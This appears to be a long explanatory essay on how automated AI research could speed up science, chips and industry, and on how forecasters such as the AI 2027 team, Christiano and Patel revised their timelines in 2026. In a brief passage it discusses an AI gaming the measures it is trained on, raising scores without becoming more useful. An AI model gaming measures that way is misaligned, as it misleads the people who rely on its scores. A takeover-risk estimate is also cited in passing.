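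By a rough calculation, fitting the next century of research into a decade would take an average of 125 times today's research effort. This assumes that human effort would otherwise keep growing by 4% a year, so that the next hundred years would contain about 1,250 times as much of it as this year. Duplicated work raises the requirement to about 650 times today's effort, using the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt uses for AI research. If AI started level with human researchers and the number of AI copies grew 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, it would reach that level in just over two years. With sixfold annual growth, it would take less than four.

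The world could therefore do a century's worth of thinking in a decade. The argument is weaker when it moves from more thinking to more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last century running ten times as fast, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The real interval was six and a half years, and the Manhattan Project spent most of its money building and running huge plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium. Cleverer physicists might have found a design that needed smaller plants, but the project would still have had to build them.

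AI would probably speed up some fields more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up the most, and particle physics and drug development the least, because their experiments are slow or expensive. If AI can do all the research, a century's worth of progress within ten years seems plausible in the fastest fields. Matching that in particle physics or drug development would require large gains from working in parallel and choosing experiments better, and the main results might take more than a decade to arrive.

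### Better chips, and more of them

Physical delays affect AI too, if better software stops being enough to keep progress accelerating. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe two further loops that could take over. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more chip factories, including everything that supplies them, from mining onwards. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough and which leave out human obstacles such as regulation:

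| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten |

The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to accelerate. New ideas get harder to find, but if robots can do all the work of building robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many in the same time. Any improvement in their design makes the next doubling quicker. Chip research also has a strong record, with each doubling of spending yielding roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar.

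A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling roughly every twelve months.

They put the chance of acceleration at 75% when software and chip technology improve together, and at 90% with all three loops. A weak software loop might therefore only delay an intelligence explosion. In one of their scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Progress then picks up again, slowly at first, as AI takes over chip design and later chip production.

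### How quickly an automated industry could double

The same reasoning applies to industry as a whole. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the first gains to come from people. AI could watch factory and building workers through phone cameras and give them moment-to-moment expert advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double workers' productivity, that better management would triple firms' productivity, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. This gain could happen only once because there are limits to how efficiently people can work.

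After that, growth would depend on robots that can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, the first doubling would take on the order of a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also gets roughly a year for a fully automated economy, but uses US tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates assume robots that can do every physical job, and nobody has built such robots.

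Later doublings would be quicker because production gets cheaper with experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings and the first takes a year, then the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. After these nine doublings, a little over five years in total, there would be 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take six weeks.

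By the same arithmetic, the doubling time would soon fall to days, but growth might reach the limits of energy supply first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If an automated economy started at today's size and needed energy in proportion to its output, it could double only 10 to 13 times, and the last doubling would take three to six weeks. More efficient machines would allow further doublings.

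Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the ultimate limit on how fast industry could double. Fruit flies can double in number within days, so small machines might be able to as well, though fruit flies can't do the industrial work those machines would have to do. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected on an online forum that a factory powered by solar panels may have a much longer minimum doubling time. Today's panels take roughly a year to produce as much energy as went into making them, so a solar-powered industry would need far better panels or another source of energy to double every week. A first doubling time of a year is much better supported than an eventual one of days.

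### Robots and firms today

Current robot production is far from any of this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, it would pass a million a year in 2028. But Epoch AI warns that humanoid production is growing from a tiny, unusual base. Production of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months, and at that rate humanoid production would pass a million a year around 2030. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry that makes about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

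These trends reflect ordinary human management, so AI that ran the factories might speed them up. But a count of robots doesn't show what they can do. A million humanoids a year would add little to the supply of physical labour if they could do only a few simple jobs, and even a million excellent ones would be a small addition to a world workforce of more than three billion.

Businesses can adopt AI software much faster than they can buy robots, and AI companies have adopted it within months. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of AI users among researchers increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth to over $7,000 within one summer.

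Firms outside AI have been much slower to take up better methods, even ones their competitors already use. Studies that Davidson and Hadshar cite suggest that top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Part of the gap comes from better equipment, but some of it probably comes from knowledge and organisation that other firms could have copied years ago. Cheap expert advice from AI might help them catch up. But if they first have to retrain staff, satisfy insurers and replace machinery, adoption could take the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even after AI research has become machine-paced.

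## What forecasters expected and how they have revised

In 2025, forecasters disagreed more about how faster AI research would affect the rest of the world than about whether AI research would speed up. For the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both. They questioned 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The study took place more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

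Forecasters first gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters. Even if progress ran at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times the old pace in 2028 to meet this test, because 2027 and 2028 make up the last period that qualifies.

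METR then asked what the forecasters would think if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many forecasters already expected that by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

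The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI would match people in all areas. The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to limit the effects. Slow construction is a good reason to doubt that energy use will double in a year, but a weaker reason to doubt a disaster, which may not require building much.

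With 18 participants, a few people could shift any of these medians. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Inside and outside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

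Researchers could take the risk seriously without expecting explosive growth, and in 16 interviews they gave technical reasons to doubt it. Eleven discussed computing power as a limit and five discussed data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to try, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The company researchers may know more, since they have watched progress from the inside and discuss the subject regularly. One academic, by contrast, said that raising it risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The interviews aren't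 enough to tell which of these explanations accounts for the difference.

They also can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions. Researchers who think the subject is silly are unlikely to have written such papers or spent an hour discussing it.

Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will have even less evidence about a take-off once it begins.

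### The record of AI 2027's authors

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. In its scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a take-off from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's announcement, suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

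The table follows the two main forecasters. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | later |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
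| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

The first revision moved the forecasts later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a new model from December 2025 that put fully automated programming three to five years later than the team's old model had, largely because the new model had smaller early speed-ups.

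In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that their quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI's contribution to AI research was behind schedule, mainly because they had overestimated it at the start.

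At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of the take-off was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

Then the forecasts started to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the task length to one year.

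By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and wrote that their timelines "haven't changed much". They were still very uncertain, and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They had also added training runs to their model, which made very fast take-offs less likely.

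Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the team's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the team's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland's August median for an easier milestone had been at least two years later than his new date for this one.

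They checked the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much researchers say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
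| The team's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The last result moves later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The team gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all office work as well as top experts before 2028. The superhuman AI researcher is expected in the same year, so the step from one to the other could easily take less than a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 as well.

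### Christiano, Patel and those who disagree

Christiano had argued for a gradual take-off since 2018, so his forecasts of November 2026 attracted attention. He is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, he said he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). Six days later, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

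Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the board member cited METR's finding at Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. In Toronto he had asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but noted that companies are also investing far more in automating it.

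Christiano has changed his dates more than his general picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. If Anthropic's doubled pace counts as the first doubling of speed in the pattern Christiano once suggested, the rest of the pattern would take about a year.

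Patel's revision was about as large. He moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2030 at the latest, and wrote in the same essay that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. In later replies to critics, he expected automated research to compress about six years of progress, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into one year.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial data, which AI researchers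 can do without expertise in other fields. His reply addresses the worry about who would supply the data better than it addresses the worry about gaming, because an AI that optimises hard for a few measures may improve its scores without becoming more useful.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagrees mainly about software. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, published by Patel, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that better AI on a fixed stock of chips would set off a long feedback loop within three years. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He still expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the largest online games store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

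Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revisions but argues that many of them should have come months earlier. He asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

### How much rests on one report

Lifland and colleagues name METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their revision. Their figure of 1.7 matches the doubled pace divided by 1.2, the pace that METR's estimates imply without AI. Other plausible inputs give quite different answers:

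| Overall pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 44% | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.1 |

The paces of 1.3 and 3 are the ends of METR's range. The 44% figure allows for Tadepalli's objection about computing power for experiments. In the first row, the speed-up is no greater than a version of the team's model assumes for May, which removes much of the reason for the November revision.

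The forecast would not return all the way to 2030, though. The trends in Anthropic's automation and in researchers' own reports don't depend on METR's estimate, and they point to late 2027 and mid-2028. Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder was already November 2027. The results in mathematics are also separate evidence, and anyone can inspect many of them.

The three revisions came within a week of one another and are not independent. Lifland's team, Christiano and Patel all relied on METR's report, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. Their agreement so adds little to the evidence they share.

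### Errors in both directions

In 2025, *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Its team then lowered their expectations, but their models had given a very low probability to a speed-up as large as the one apparent by November 2026. The latest revision could be another overcorrection, particularly if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range.

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though it was also sometimes too cautious. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning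 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. An AI solved one in 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026.

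These scores concern progress made while people still did much of the research. They are a reason to put less trust in forecasts that AI will take a long time to reach some ability, but they don't test estimates of how fast progress will go after AI takes over the research. Forecasters have done much better on the economy than on AI itself. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.
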